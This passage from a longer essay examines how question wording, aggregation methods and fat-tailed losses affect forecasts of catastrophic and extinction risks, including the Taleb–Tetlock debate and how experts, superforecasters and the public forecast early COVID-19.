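### Four ways a question can change the answer

People often take a question's scale as a hint about a sensible answer. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) is the classic demonstration for risks of death. The researchers asked people how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes, and gave each group one true figure to start from. One group was told that motor accidents killed 50,000 people a year, the other that electrocution killed 1,000. The second group generally gave lower estimates for the same causes.

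On a percentage scale, 1% is the lowest whole number above zero, so someone who wants to say "very unlikely" may choose it without meaning one in a hundred. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that the most common answer in its earlier US survey on extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, though the median was around 15%. Even an optimist may give a higher number than 1%. Karger paraphrased an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about the risk of extinction from AI but, when asked whether she thought the chance was zero, answered that it was maybe 15%.

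When surveys use the same scale, agreement between them is weak evidence that the numbers are meaningful. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a survey of 395 people in the United States, found a median of 5% for extinction within 100 years, the same as the institute's first figure. Both groups may have chosen from the same few round percentages.

Rounding to zero has the opposite effect. In the four sets of XPT extinction forecasts examined in *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, between 3% and 6% of the answers were exactly zero. Superforecasters gave 25 of the 31 zeros, though they were only about half of the participants. They probably didn't all think extinction was impossible. A person who believes the chance is 1 in 10 million may see no point in typing the decimals, but the difference matters a lot to anyone estimating expected deaths among eight billion people.

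Merely asking about a remote possibility can also make it seem more likely. Karger and colleagues write that people tend to ignore probabilities close to zero until a question draws attention to them, and then give them too much weight. They cite Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which is indirect evidence because it describes how people weight stated probabilities when choosing between gambles. Someone who buys a lottery ticket can overweight a 1-in-a-million chance of winning while knowing the odds. If the effect extends to estimates, though, a four-month tournament on extinction could raise participants' estimates of its probability.

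The last mechanism is unpacking, which means splitting an event into its possible causes. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked Stanford students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. The average answers were:

| Cause of death | Asked as one category | Sum of three separate parts | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | 73% | 92% |
| Unnatural | 32% | 53% | 8% |

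Natural deaths were split into heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%). Splitting the category raised the total for both natural and unnatural deaths, which made it more accurate for natural deaths and less accurate for unnatural ones. A higher total after splitting might therefore mean that people remembered causes they had overlooked, or only that they gave each cause some probability because it was named.

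An organiser can also lower an estimate by splitting the event into stages that all have to happen. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance to each of four necessary stages, each time assuming the earlier ones have happened, ends up with 0.16%. Vasco Grilo suggested something similar in a comment on *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023). Under the XPT's definition, extinction requires the loss of about 99.99994% of humanity, and he suspects many forecasters were imagining losses of 99% to 99.99%. If he's right, questions about the intermediate death tolls would bring the extinction estimates down.

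### Comparison with known risks

The most obvious remedy is to give people a familiar risk for comparison. Karger demonstrated this on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000, so her error shrank from a factor of at least 20 to 1.4. The comparison raised her estimate, so examples of rare events don't always lower people's estimates. This was one person answering one question, and Karger said he didn't know whether the method helps on average.

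Her guess improved because she knew something about both dangers. She reasoned that people now rarely die from lightning and that allergies to stings are fairly common. Respondents have much less to reason from when the question is about extinction from AI, and they can treat the list of comparisons itself as a scale, as those who picked its lowest entry seem to have done.

The comparisons also have to cover the same period as the forecast. Mellers and colleagues give the annual risk of an American dying in a flood as 1 in 8 million, which adds up to about 1 in 100,000 over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. A respondent who compares the annual flood risk with the risk of extinction by 2100 could be wrong by a factor of 78, apart from any error in judging the risk from AI.

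Karger also described an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov that compares ways of asking for low and moderate probabilities, using questions whose answers researchers can establish. Early results suggested that some ways produce more accurate forecasts than others, but only a few hundred people had taken part by then, and Karger didn't know whether the finding would hold up.

### Orders of magnitude and consistency checks

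In another comment on the institute's plans, Stan Pinsent proposed asking for the order of magnitude first. A forecaster would say whether the chance is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and then give a more precise estimate within that range. This doesn't require knowing anything about lightning, and it makes the step from 1% to 0.1% as prominent as the step from 10% to 1%. The proposal is untested, and the answers could also depend on where the list of ranges ends. If people tend to choose ranges near the middle, a list that ends at 1 in a billion will get lower estimates than one that ends at 1 in 10,000.

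Pinsent also suggested showing forecasters what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives 1% to extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% to extinction from natural pandemics would see that she has attributed 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and could then decide whether she believes that.

Researchers can also repair inconsistent answers afterwards. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (2018) describes coherentization, which adjusts a person's probabilities until they obey the rules of probability. Suppose a forecaster gives 4% to extinction overall, but 3% to AI, 2% to pandemics, 1% to nuclear war and 1% to everything else. If each answer refers to the main cause, the parts should add up to the total, but they add up to 7%. The smallest adjustment, measured by squared changes, raises the total by 0.6 points and lowers each part by 0.6, so that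 both come to 4.6%. There is evidence that such adjustments can make judgments more accurate. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, discusses a related method that gives more weight to people whose answers are more consistent, and reports that earlier research found it can also improve accuracy.

Consistency checks would catch the unpacking effect, but they can miss an error in overall scale. If the forecaster divided all her corrected numbers by 1,000, the parts would still add up to the total. In the public survey, the AI median was below the median for all causes in both formats, so neither set of medians looks inconsistent. The contradiction appears only when the same people answer in both formats. Asking everyone in both formats would at least show which forecasters have a stable opinion.

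A question can also fix the probability and ask for the quantity. "How likely are more than a million deaths?" then becomes "What death toll has a 1% chance of being exceeded?" *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, by Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, compared the two formats with 1,147 people on ordinary questions, such as the exchange rate of the rouble. Accuracy in the first survey correlated with accuracy in the last at 0.58 when people estimated quantities, but at only 0.26 when they estimated probabilities. Asking for quantities is therefore better at identifying good forecasters. But the most extreme probabilities in the study's example were 5% and 95%, and some participants got confused and gave quantities that fell where they should have risen.

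### Simulated worlds

Forecasters can't learn from scores on extinction forecasts, so Karger and colleagues want people to practise on simulated worlds where the researchers know the answer. For example, researchers could run a computer model of pandemics a million times. If a billion simulated people died in each of 400 runs, the true probability of that outcome in the simulated world would be 0.04%. Forecasters who had studied the model's rules could then find out whether their estimate was ten times too high (0.4%) or too low (0.004%). The institute proposed in its 2023 plans to use such worlds to test whether top forecasters can tell very small probabilities apart.

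This would test the fourth premise much better than anything in the original tournaments. If a forecaster failed it, we would have little reason to trust her to be precise about the real world. Passing would prove less, because she would have been given the simulation's rules, and nobody has equivalent rules for advanced AI. Karger and colleagues also warn that a century of research has found it hard to make training in one subject transfer to another, even when the two differ only superficially.

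### Combining the answers of a group

The XPT's headline numbers are medians, and with tiny probabilities the choice of average can matter as much as the wording of the question. If five forecasters put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%, the mean is 7.2% and the median is 1%. The geometric mean of odds, which is the fifth root of the product of the five odds, gives 0.74% when converted back into a probability. The table shows what happens when only the lowest forecaster's answer changes.

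| Lowest answer | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 7.2% | 1% | 0.74% |
| 1 in 30 million | 7.2% | 1% | 0.15% |
| 0% | 7.2% | 1% | 0% |
| 0%, left out of the calculation | 9.0% | 3% | 2.1% |

The question format can produce differences as large as that between 0.01% and 1 in 30 million, and the geometric mean is very sensitive to them. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, regardless of the other forecasts. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* avoids this problem by leaving zeros out of all its averages for the XPT, but this excludes the most sceptical participants, most of whom are superforecasters.

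The mean has the opposite weakness. Low answers barely affect it, but if the highest forecaster said 60% instead of 30%, it would rise from 7.2% to 13.2%, while the geometric mean would rise only to 0.95%. Neither change affects the median, which makes it a safe choice when some answers are careless. But the median also doesn't reflect how high the 30% answer is, even if that forecaster is the only one who understands the danger.

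None of the three is correct in every case. The mean makes sense if you think each forecaster is equally likely to be the one who is right. The geometric mean makes more sense if forecasters' errors are mostly multiplicative, so that overestimating by a factor of ten is as common as underestimating by a factor of ten.

The choice between median and mean also affects how to read the public survey. The median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, which requires only that about half the respondents gave extremely low answers. If one respondent in five had still put the chance of extinction at 5% or more, the mean would have been at least 1%.

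## Yes/no probabilities and exposure to fat-tailed losses

Even an accurate probability of a catastrophe doesn't measure how many people it would kill. The fifth premise of the argument from the record was that forecasters should be asked for a yes/no probability. The best-known critic of this premise is Nassim Taleb, a former options trader. Philip Tetlock, who started out as Taleb's co-author, has defended the tournaments against his criticism.

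### Right about the event, wrong about its size

Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguish two kinds of prediction. A binary prediction is about something that either happens or doesn't, such as a candidate winning an election. A "vanilla" prediction, a term from options trading, is about a quantity that can take many values, such as a company's profit or the number of people killed in a war. Most real losses are quantities of this sort. One of the paper's examples, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, is the First World War. A few observers saw that the great powers might fight, but almost nobody foresaw twenty million deaths.

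Taleb (2019) gives a financial example in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*. In 2007, Morgan Stanley expected the property market to collapse and set up trades to profit from it, but these would make money only in a mild decline and would lose it in a severe one. The decline was severe, so the bank lost $10 billion even though it had predicted the crisis correctly.

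In *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, Taleb says people can become good at binary predictions, at least over short periods and with rapid feedback. But he worries that getting better at these predictions can make people overlook their exposure to a catastrophe.

### The argument from fat tails

Taleb's objection to the tournaments has four steps:

1. The harm from a catastrophe depends on its size as well as on whether it happens.
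2. When losses are fat-tailed, rare extremes account for much of the average loss.
3. Tournaments score only whether an event happened.
4. Success in tournaments is therefore no evidence of skill at judging how much people stand to lose.

A distribution is fat-tailed if extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. Among events that kill more than *K* people, the share that kill more than *x* is:

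share above *x* = (*K*/*x*)^α

The tail exponent α measures how quickly larger tolls become rarer, so a smaller exponent means a fatter tail. If α is above 1, the average toll among events with tolls above *K* is *K* × α/(α − 1). If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

Suppose that in each of two worlds there is a 10% chance of an event that kills more than 1 million people.

| | Tail exponent 2 | Tail exponent 1.1 |
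|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than 1 million deaths | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of more than 10 million | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Chance of more than 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Average toll beyond 1 million | 2 million | 11 million |
| Expected deaths from such events | 200,000 | 1.1 million |

A forecaster who says 10% is right in both worlds and can expect the same Brier score in each, but expected deaths are 5.5 times as high in the second. Thin-tailed quantities don't have this problem. Taleb calculates that for a normal distribution, the average outcome beyond the 1% threshold is about 1.14 times the threshold.

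Greater uncertainty can even lower the probability of a large loss while raising the expected loss from such events, so a decision-maker who looked only at the probability would think the danger had fallen. Taleb shows this with the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal curve. If the average toll stays at 1 million deaths but the standard deviation of the logarithm rises from 1 to 2, then by his formulas the chance of more than a million deaths falls from 31% to 16%, while the expected deaths from tolls that high rise from about 690,000 to 840,000.

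The first three steps are sound, but the fourth is overstated. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write that skill at predicting the probability "provides no information" on the expected loss. But the expected loss from events beyond a threshold is the probability of crossing it multiplied by the average loss beyond it. In either world in the table, expected deaths would double if the right probability were 20% instead of 10%. An accurate probability is therefore useful to anyone who can estimate the shape of the tail from other evidence. It becomes useless only if the average loss is infinite, because the expected loss is then infinite at any probability above zero.

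### How fat the tails are

Whether the average loss is infinite depends on the subject. Contagion tends to produce fat tails because each case causes others. Over 60 days, an epidemic that grows by 10% a day becomes about 300 times as large, and one that grows by 12% a day about 900 times. A modest error in the growth rate becomes a large error in the death toll. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that growth rates can be thin-tailed even when the resulting deaths are not.

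Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied major epidemics from the past 2,500 years and estimated a tail exponent below 1. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, report that the exponent stayed below 1 when they repeatedly picked 30 of the 72 epidemics at random. They conclude that nobody can forecast the average toll of a pandemic, and they advise treating any quantity with an exponent of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice. Averages of such quantities stabilize very slowly as observations accumulate. When a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the wealth, an average needs about 100 trillion observations to be as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution.

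The infinite average is disputed. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) finds that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite average, fits the same epidemics nearly as well. But *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) warns against disregarding the risk even if the log-normal is right.

The average toll can't be infinite, because there are only about 8 billion people to kill. Cirillo and Taleb accept this and call the risk "large yet finite". In the world with exponent 1.1, capping tolls at 8 billion lowers the average for events with more than a million deaths from 11 million to 6.9 million. The power law fitted in the *Scientific comment* has an exponent of 0.344, and the same cap lowers its average from infinity to about 550 million. That fit would also mean that 1 in 22 epidemics with more than a million deaths would kill everybody,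 which is hard to believe. The power law probably fails somewhere below 8 billion, but *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* cautions that the results depend on where and how sharply the tail is cut off, and that researchers can't simply assume a cut-off.

Taleb's approach has an advantage over yes/no scoring. If researchers know the sizes of past disasters and can assume a Pareto tail, they can estimate its exponent from fairly few events. To favour an exponent of 1.1 over 2 by the 20-to-1 standard used earlier for rare events, they would need on average about 14 events with more than a million deaths if 1.1 is right. They would need about 20 to favour 2 if 2 is right. Scores on the question "Will more than a million people die?" would never distinguish the two exponents.

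But the approach needs a history of comparable disasters, and there isn't one for extinction from AI. Even for pandemics, Taleb and his co-authors say that the historical intervals between them are now a poor guide to the present risk because people travel more.

### What the tournaments were for

In the 2020 paper, Taleb and colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade" and accused its researchers of using "sports-like" tournaments to build survival functions, which give the chance of exceeding each possible size of loss. Tetlock and colleagues replied that they had never tried to do this. They compared dismissing their programme for not measuring extreme risks to dismissing a 30% improvement in human eyesight because people still can't see predators miles away.

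They also accuse Taleb of changing his standards. In *The Black Swan* he praised Tetlock's 2005 study, which used Brier scores to show that political experts were badly calibrated, so they ask why the same score can't show that other forecasters are well calibrated. It can for yes/no questions, but passing this easier test doesn't show that forecasters could pass a harder one, even though failing it is evidence against their expertise.

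Tetlock and colleagues agree that estimating the deaths from, say, a war between the United States and China would take different methods. Forecasters would have to give a probability distribution over death tolls, scored by a rule such as the logarithmic one. But *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) reports a proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish forecasts with different tails. Two forecasters could agree about every toll up to 100 million and disagree wildly about higher ones, yet get almost the same average score because tolls that high are so rare. Researchers can still compare the forecasters' tails with the sizes of past disasters, where records exist.

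Tetlock and colleagues also concede that their methods should help less as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested them on extreme risks. Their reply therefore defends the tournaments, but it doesn't support citing the results as a reason to believe an estimate of a 1% chance of extinction.

The two sides disagree about what their joint 2013 paper meant. Tetlock and colleagues say it recognised that their research programmes are complementary. Taleb and colleagues say it meant the opposite for fat-tailed quantities, and that this is why Taleb refused to take part in IARPA's tournament. The abstract fits Taleb's account better, since it includes a warning that using binary bets to protect against open-ended losses "can be disastrous". Tetlock's group also challenged Taleb to publish the results of his investment strategies, and Taleb's group asked why superforecasters weren't rich.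 Neither investment results nor personal wealth would show whether tournament skill extends to extreme losses.

### Precaution and probabilities

Taleb thinks people should act on some dangers without waiting for a good forecast, because those dangers could cause ruin, a loss that nobody can recover from. Someone who keeps playing Russian roulette will eventually die, so the average winnings are irrelevant. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails for dangers that could destroy a whole system, and they would require evidence that such a danger is harmless before tolerating it. On this view, more uncertainty strengthens the case for action, just as passengers who doubt their pilot's skill should get off the plane while they still can. Acting early also takes fewer resources when the danger multiplies, as a new infection does.

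They limit this rule to fat-tailed, multiplicative processes that threaten the whole system, and write that there are "frivolous risk claims" just as there are frivolous lawsuits. The rule doesn't cover car accidents, because one crash doesn't cause thousands of others.

Tetlock and colleagues reply that people can't use this limit to sort serious claims from frivolous ones without probabilities. Someone can invent a story in which genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, cause a worldwide disaster. If no story is too improbable to count, anyone with enough imagination can block any technology. Preparing for every danger would also cost too much, so governments have to set priorities based partly on how likely each danger seems.

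This reply is convincing for new technologies. When a virus is already spreading, Taleb's rule works well without a precise forecast, because everyone can see that the process is multiplicative. When a danger is speculative, somebody first has to judge how likely the process is to start. Taleb's own examples also depend on probabilities. Russian roulette is a terrible game because the chance of death is one in six, and people accept far smaller chances whenever they drive. Similarly, every passenger has some doubt about the pilot, but very few get off the plane, because the doubt is usually small.

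Tetlock's group separates forecasters' accuracy, which determines their ROC curve, from the threshold for acting, which policymakers choose. Someone who is very afraid of missing a disaster can sound the alarm at a very low probability without claiming that the probability is high. For a precaution that would certainly prevent the disaster, a simple rule is to act when:

probability > cost of the precaution / loss from the disaster

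A precaution that costs a thousandth of the loss is worth taking at any probability above 0.1%. For extinction from AI, both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are above that threshold. If the precaution costs a hundredth of the loss, only the experts' figure justifies it.

In their 2023 rejoinder, Taleb and colleagues ask whether moving the estimate for a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would ever make a practical difference. By the same rule, it would if some decision had a threshold between those figures, which won't be common. Tetlock and colleagues choose a more favourable example, in which a US president's estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 rises from 1% to 10% after intelligence briefings in late 2019. A tenfold change crosses many more thresholds, and the two estimates of extinction from AI differ by almost as large a factor.

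### A loss with an upper limit

Extinction differs from the losses in Taleb's examples because no larger loss is possible. In the 2019 paper he treats death tolls as open-ended because their upper limit is remote. This is reasonable for a toll of 1 million, which could still grow 8,000-fold, but extinction is the upper limit, so the expected deaths from it are its probability multiplied by the population. Taleb accepts that yes/no forecasts suit a single patient's survival, and extinction resembles that case more than an epidemic of unknown size. People who also count the loss of future generations will put a much higher value on avoiding extinction, but they still need its probability.

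The upper limit also weakens the new mathematical result in the 2023 rejoinder. Taleb and colleagues show that when the tail is fat enough, a small error in a probability can produce an infinite error in the corresponding size of loss. The error can be infinite because they let the probability get arbitrarily close to zero and the loss grow without limit. If losses are capped at 8 billion deaths, the error is finite, though it could still be enormous.

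The objection applies more strongly to the XPT's question about catastrophe, where "yes" covers anything from the death of 10% of humanity to the death of everyone. One person who gave the superforecasters' median answers, 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction, would expect between 144 million and about 720 million deaths in a population of 8 billion. The low figure assumes that every catastrophe short of extinction kills 10% of humanity, and the high figure assumes that every one kills almost everybody. The experts' medians of 20% and 6% imply between 592 million and 1.6 billion. The ranges overlap, so the superforecasters could expect more deaths than the experts despite giving both events lower probabilities.

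More yes/no questions would largely solve this problem. If forecasters also gave the chances of losing 25%, 50% and 90% of humanity, their answers would show the shape of the tail between 10% and extinction. A finite number of binary bets can approximate a loss with an upper limit, provided the gaps between thresholds are small. Taleb's objection that it takes an infinite series applies to open-ended losses. The fifth premise is therefore sound for extinction, and better questions could make it sound for smaller catastrophes, though forecasters would have to estimate another small probability for each added threshold.

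## Forecasts in the first months of COVID-19

COVID-19 is the nearest thing forecasters have had to a test on a catastrophe. It killed far less than 10% of humanity, so it doesn't meet the XPT's definition, but it was the kind of fast-multiplying danger that worries Taleb, and people made dated forecasts about it that researchers can score. No group did well at all three of the forecasting tasks, which were foreseeing a pandemic before 2020, recognising this one in January and February, and projecting its course from March. Arguments about the forecasts often mix these tasks up.

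### Warnings before 2020

Specialists probably did best before 2020. Tetlock and colleagues call the pandemic a "grayish" swan, closer to an expected event than to an unimaginable one, and note that microbiology textbooks had warned of such a catastrophe 20 years earlier. Tetlock also told Law (2020), in *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*, that the experts were "really good at warning us about the fundamental danger". But a textbook warning has no date or probability, so nobody can score it. The superforecasters' short-range tournament record doesn't help assess long-range warnings either.

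### The 200,000-case question

The best-documented forecast was of how many cases the World Health Organization (WHO) would have reported by 20 March 2020. Good Judgment's public forecasting site opened the question on 28 January, when the count was 2,798 (Good Judgment Open, *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported*, 2020). The company's superforecasters also answered it.

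| Date | Latest reported cases | Superforecasters' forecast for 20 March |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | about 24,000 in China | 100,000 to 200,000 |
| 20 February | over 72,000 | 3% chance of more than 200,000 |
| Early March | | 96% chance of 100,000 to 200,000 |
| 13 March | 125,288 | 86% chance of 100,000 to 200,000, 13% chance of more |

The count passed 200,000 on 19 March. The early-February forecast comes from Law, and the 3% comes from *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex. The March figures come from Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020). The 18 February count of 72,000 comes from Fry's *The coronavirus picture gets clearer with updated infection, death numbers* (2020).

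Law cites the early-February forecast as a success, noting that the world reached 200,000 cases one day before the deadline. The forecast was wrong, but it was a respectable near miss because the superforecasters had expected cases to at least quadruple. Their later forecasts are harder to defend. According to the Winton Centre's *New blog*, they saw no reason to revise the 3% two weeks later, and in early March they were almost certain of a wrong answer.

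The 3% forecast had some basis in February. Only about 1,000 of the known cases were outside China, and China's lockdown was slowing its outbreak. If China's total stopped near 80,000, the rest of the world would need about 120,000 cases by the deadline, so its count would have to double roughly every four days for four weeks. A 3% forecast was in effect a bet that other countries would contain the virus. But the worldwide count had doubled about every five days between 27 January and 18 February, so such growth had a very recent precedent.

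By 13 March this defence no longer worked. The count had risen by about 5,000 one day and 7,000 the next, and Eurasia Group calculated that "at this rate" it would reach around 190,000 by the deadline. The calculation treats the daily increase as roughly constant, a mistake people also make in laboratory studies of exponential growth. If the increase had instead grown by 10% a day from 7,000, the total would have reached about 213,000. Eurasia Group still warned that the count could easily pass 200,000, which is hard to reconcile with a 13% chance.

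On the 0-to-1 scale, the 3% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.94. A 20% forecast would have scored 0.64 and given the actual outcome about 6.7 times as much probability. One such miss doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated.

The superforecasters' economic forecasts were also too optimistic. On 6 March, Eurasia Group reported that they gave a 51% chance that the euro area would have no quarter of contraction between July 2019 and the end of 2020, down from 78% in early February. The euro area's economy shrank in each of the first two quarters of 2020. According to Good Judgment's *Will coronavirus cause a US recession in 2020*, they put the chance of a US recession at 18% in January and 36% in March. The recession had begun in February. These misses all had the same cause, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

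### What others expected in January and February

Good Judgment Open's answer options show what its question writers thought plausible. In late January, when the virus had killed 80 people, Good Judgment Open (2020) asked a question based on the 774 deaths from SARS, a related disease that spread in 2002 and 2003. The options ranged from before 15 February to not before 16 May, and the question closed on 9 February. On 21 February, with about 2,000 people dead, Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) asked for the toll on 1 June. By 15 March, the toll had reached the highest option, more than 5,500. Such options, like other answer scales, can influence forecasts.

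By 19 January 2020, Metaculus users had opened a question about the number of infections before 2021, *How many human infections of the 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (Metaculus, 2020). Their accuracy is harder to judge. *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus will be reported* (Tamay, 2020) asked for the count on 17 February. The community's final estimate was 75,500 cases and the result was 71,810, but forecasters could update until the day before, when they already knew nearly the whole count.

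Some epidemiologists recognised the danger in time. In mid-February, a Harvard epidemiologist told the *Wall Street Journal* that a global pandemic was likely and could infect 40% to 70% of people within a year, according to Daily Kos' *There are officially 67,000 cases of COVID-19*. He was right about the pandemic, though his range was probably too high for the first year. A series of surveys gives a better idea of what epidemiologists in general believed than a single quotation can.

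### The weekly expert surveys

*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) is based on weekly surveys of specialists in infectious disease modelling from mid-February to mid-May 2020. Forty-one specialists took part, about 19 in a typical week. McAndrew and Reich averaged the specialists' probabilities into a group forecast.

At first the experts also underestimated the outbreak. In the first four surveys, the group's median forecast of US cases at the end of the same week was 51% too low on average. In the first five, the typical expert did worse than an "unskilled forecaster" who treated every number between the lowest and highest expert answers as equally likely. The experts' estimates of total infections in early March, including undetected ones, were 100 to 1,000 times lower than most later reconstructions, as were estimates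 from computer models at the time.

The experts forecast deaths much better than confirmed cases. On 16 March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the group gave a 45% chance of more than 250,000 US deaths by the end of the year. The count reached 336,802. A computer model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000. The longer forecast may have been better because a year's deaths depend largely on how widely a virus spreads and how lethal it is, which these experts study, while next week's confirmed cases also depend on how fast laboratories expand testing.

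McAndrew and Reich report that the expert group's 90% range for weekly cases contained the outcome all thirteen times. But Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, point out that the group's 80% range for 22 March was 7,061 to 24,180, while the outcome was 33,404. Both can be true, because a few experts with very high maximums can stretch a pooled 90% range. For 29 March, the true count exceeded the highest figure that 15 of 18 experts considered possible, so the group's range was a better guide to the danger than most of its members' ranges.

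Comparisons between epidemiological experts and Metaculus users show no clear winner. *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts versus Metaculus forecasts* criticises the experts for predicting an average of about 20,000 cases for 29 March, when by its own figure there were 122,653. Metaculus users were wrong by a similar factor on a comparable question. Later updates to it first put the experts slightly ahead in direct comparisons, then Metaculus. In early May, the experts' median forecast for US deaths in 2020 was 256,000 and Metaculus users' was 197,000. The experts were closer, but both groups' 80% ranges contained the outcome.

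From the fifth survey on, the experts' weekly case forecasts were off by only 2.5% on average. They had begun receiving weekly feedback on 9 March, though slower growth could also have made forecasting easier. Metaculus users also got plenty of feedback, from a tournament that had about 52 questions between late February and early June, according to its winner in *Lukas Gloor's Shortform*. Pandemic forecasters can also consult earlier pandemics, such as the influenza of 1918. People estimating the risk of extinction from AI have neither such feedback nor earlier cases, so learning quickly about COVID-19 doesn't show that anyone could correct an error about AI.

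### Experts and the public in Britain

Recchia and colleagues tested whether expertise helped. In April 2020, nearly all between the 7th and the 12th, 140 UK experts and 2,086 members of the public answered four questions about the end of the year. The experts, recruited through social media, included 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modellers, 35 clinicians and 19 epidemiologists, with some people in more than one group. With each estimate, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The table gives the median estimates and, in brackets, the share of people whose range contained the outcome. The "numerate" group is the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test.

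| Question | Outcome | Experts | Numerate public | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 (36%) | 25,000 (16%) | 20,000 (10%) |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million (40%) | 800,000 (12%) | 250,000 (8%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide | 4.55 | 10 (42%) | 30 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK | 11.8 | 9.5 (57%) | 30 (27%) | 40 (20%) |

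If people had been well calibrated, about three of each person's four ranges (75%) would have contained the outcome. Experts were badly overconfident, averaging 1.8, and the public was more so, averaging 0.7 among numerate people and 0.5 overall.

The public's estimates of deaths look better than their understanding of the disease because two errors partly cancelled out. Their median for UK infections was about 26 times too low, while their median for the fatality rate was more than three times too high. The experts' advantage was largest where they could use published estimates of the fatality rate. Their relative errors on UK deaths were not significantly smaller than the numerate public's.

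The survey has weaknesses. It asked people for a single estimate before a range, which tends to make the range too narrow, and the figures used to score forecasts of infections and fatality rates are themselves estimates. But other surveys found the same optimism. In mid-March, Germans were asked how many people would die of COVID-19 in their country that year, and the real toll passed their median estimate 16 days later. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a UK survey from the same month, found that health workers predicted better than other people but also underestimated the pandemic.

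None of this evidence tests superforecasters. Recchia and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't show that experts without forecasting training would beat practised forecasters. The results do show that being good with numbers was a poor substitute for knowing the subject.

### Slow to react or quick to learn?

On one reading, forecasters relied on past outbreaks that had fizzled out and reacted late. The unrevised 3% fits this well, as does *A Personal (Interim) COVID-19 Postmortem*. Its author had pushed for better pandemic forecasting for years but was slow to recognise the threat, and attributed this partly to moving away from the base rate too slowly.

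The same caution may have affected forecasts about vaccines. In late May 2020, superforecasters gave a 9% chance of a widely available vaccine before April 2021, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *'Superforecasters' Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020). Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading infectious-disease specialist, said there was a "good chance" that one would be ready by the end of 2020. US regulators authorised the first vaccine that December, and tens of millions of Americans had received a dose by April. Fauci was closer, although whether this counts as widely available depends on the exact wording of the question.

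The other reading is that forecasters updated faster than institutions and did well once data arrived. Law describes a superforecaster in the Denver mayor's office who warned puzzled colleagues about the virus as early as January. But on the 200,000-case question, the superforecasters' estimate rose to 13% only after the WHO declared a pandemic. In its account of the recession forecasts, Good Judgment says the growing pessimism was in line with that of other financial forecasters. The stock market reacted no faster, reaching a record high on 12 February.

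The claim that forecasters did well once data arrived has better support. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* cites two studies of short-term COVID-19 forecasts, one of Germany and Poland and one of the UK. In both, groups of people predicted cases better than the models did, but deaths worse than the models' combined forecast. The first reading therefore fits the superforecasters until mid-March, and the second fits forecasters in general after that.

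Alexander offers a different defence. He argues that the prediction was hard and that the real failure was the failure to act on uncertainty. In his view, even a 10% chance of a devastating pandemic should have been headline news and would have justified costly precautions. Liptay, a forecaster quoted by UnHerd, similarly says that governments should prepare for "the 95% outcome" instead of the 50% one. This is good advice, but it only works if the small probabilities are about right. The superforecasters gave a 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases, which put even their 95% outcome below 200,000. A planner who trusted them and followed Liptay's rule would not have prepared for what happened by 20 March. They might have thought a disaster later in the year was more likely, but on the question they answered, their error was large enough to change the decision.

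### False alarms

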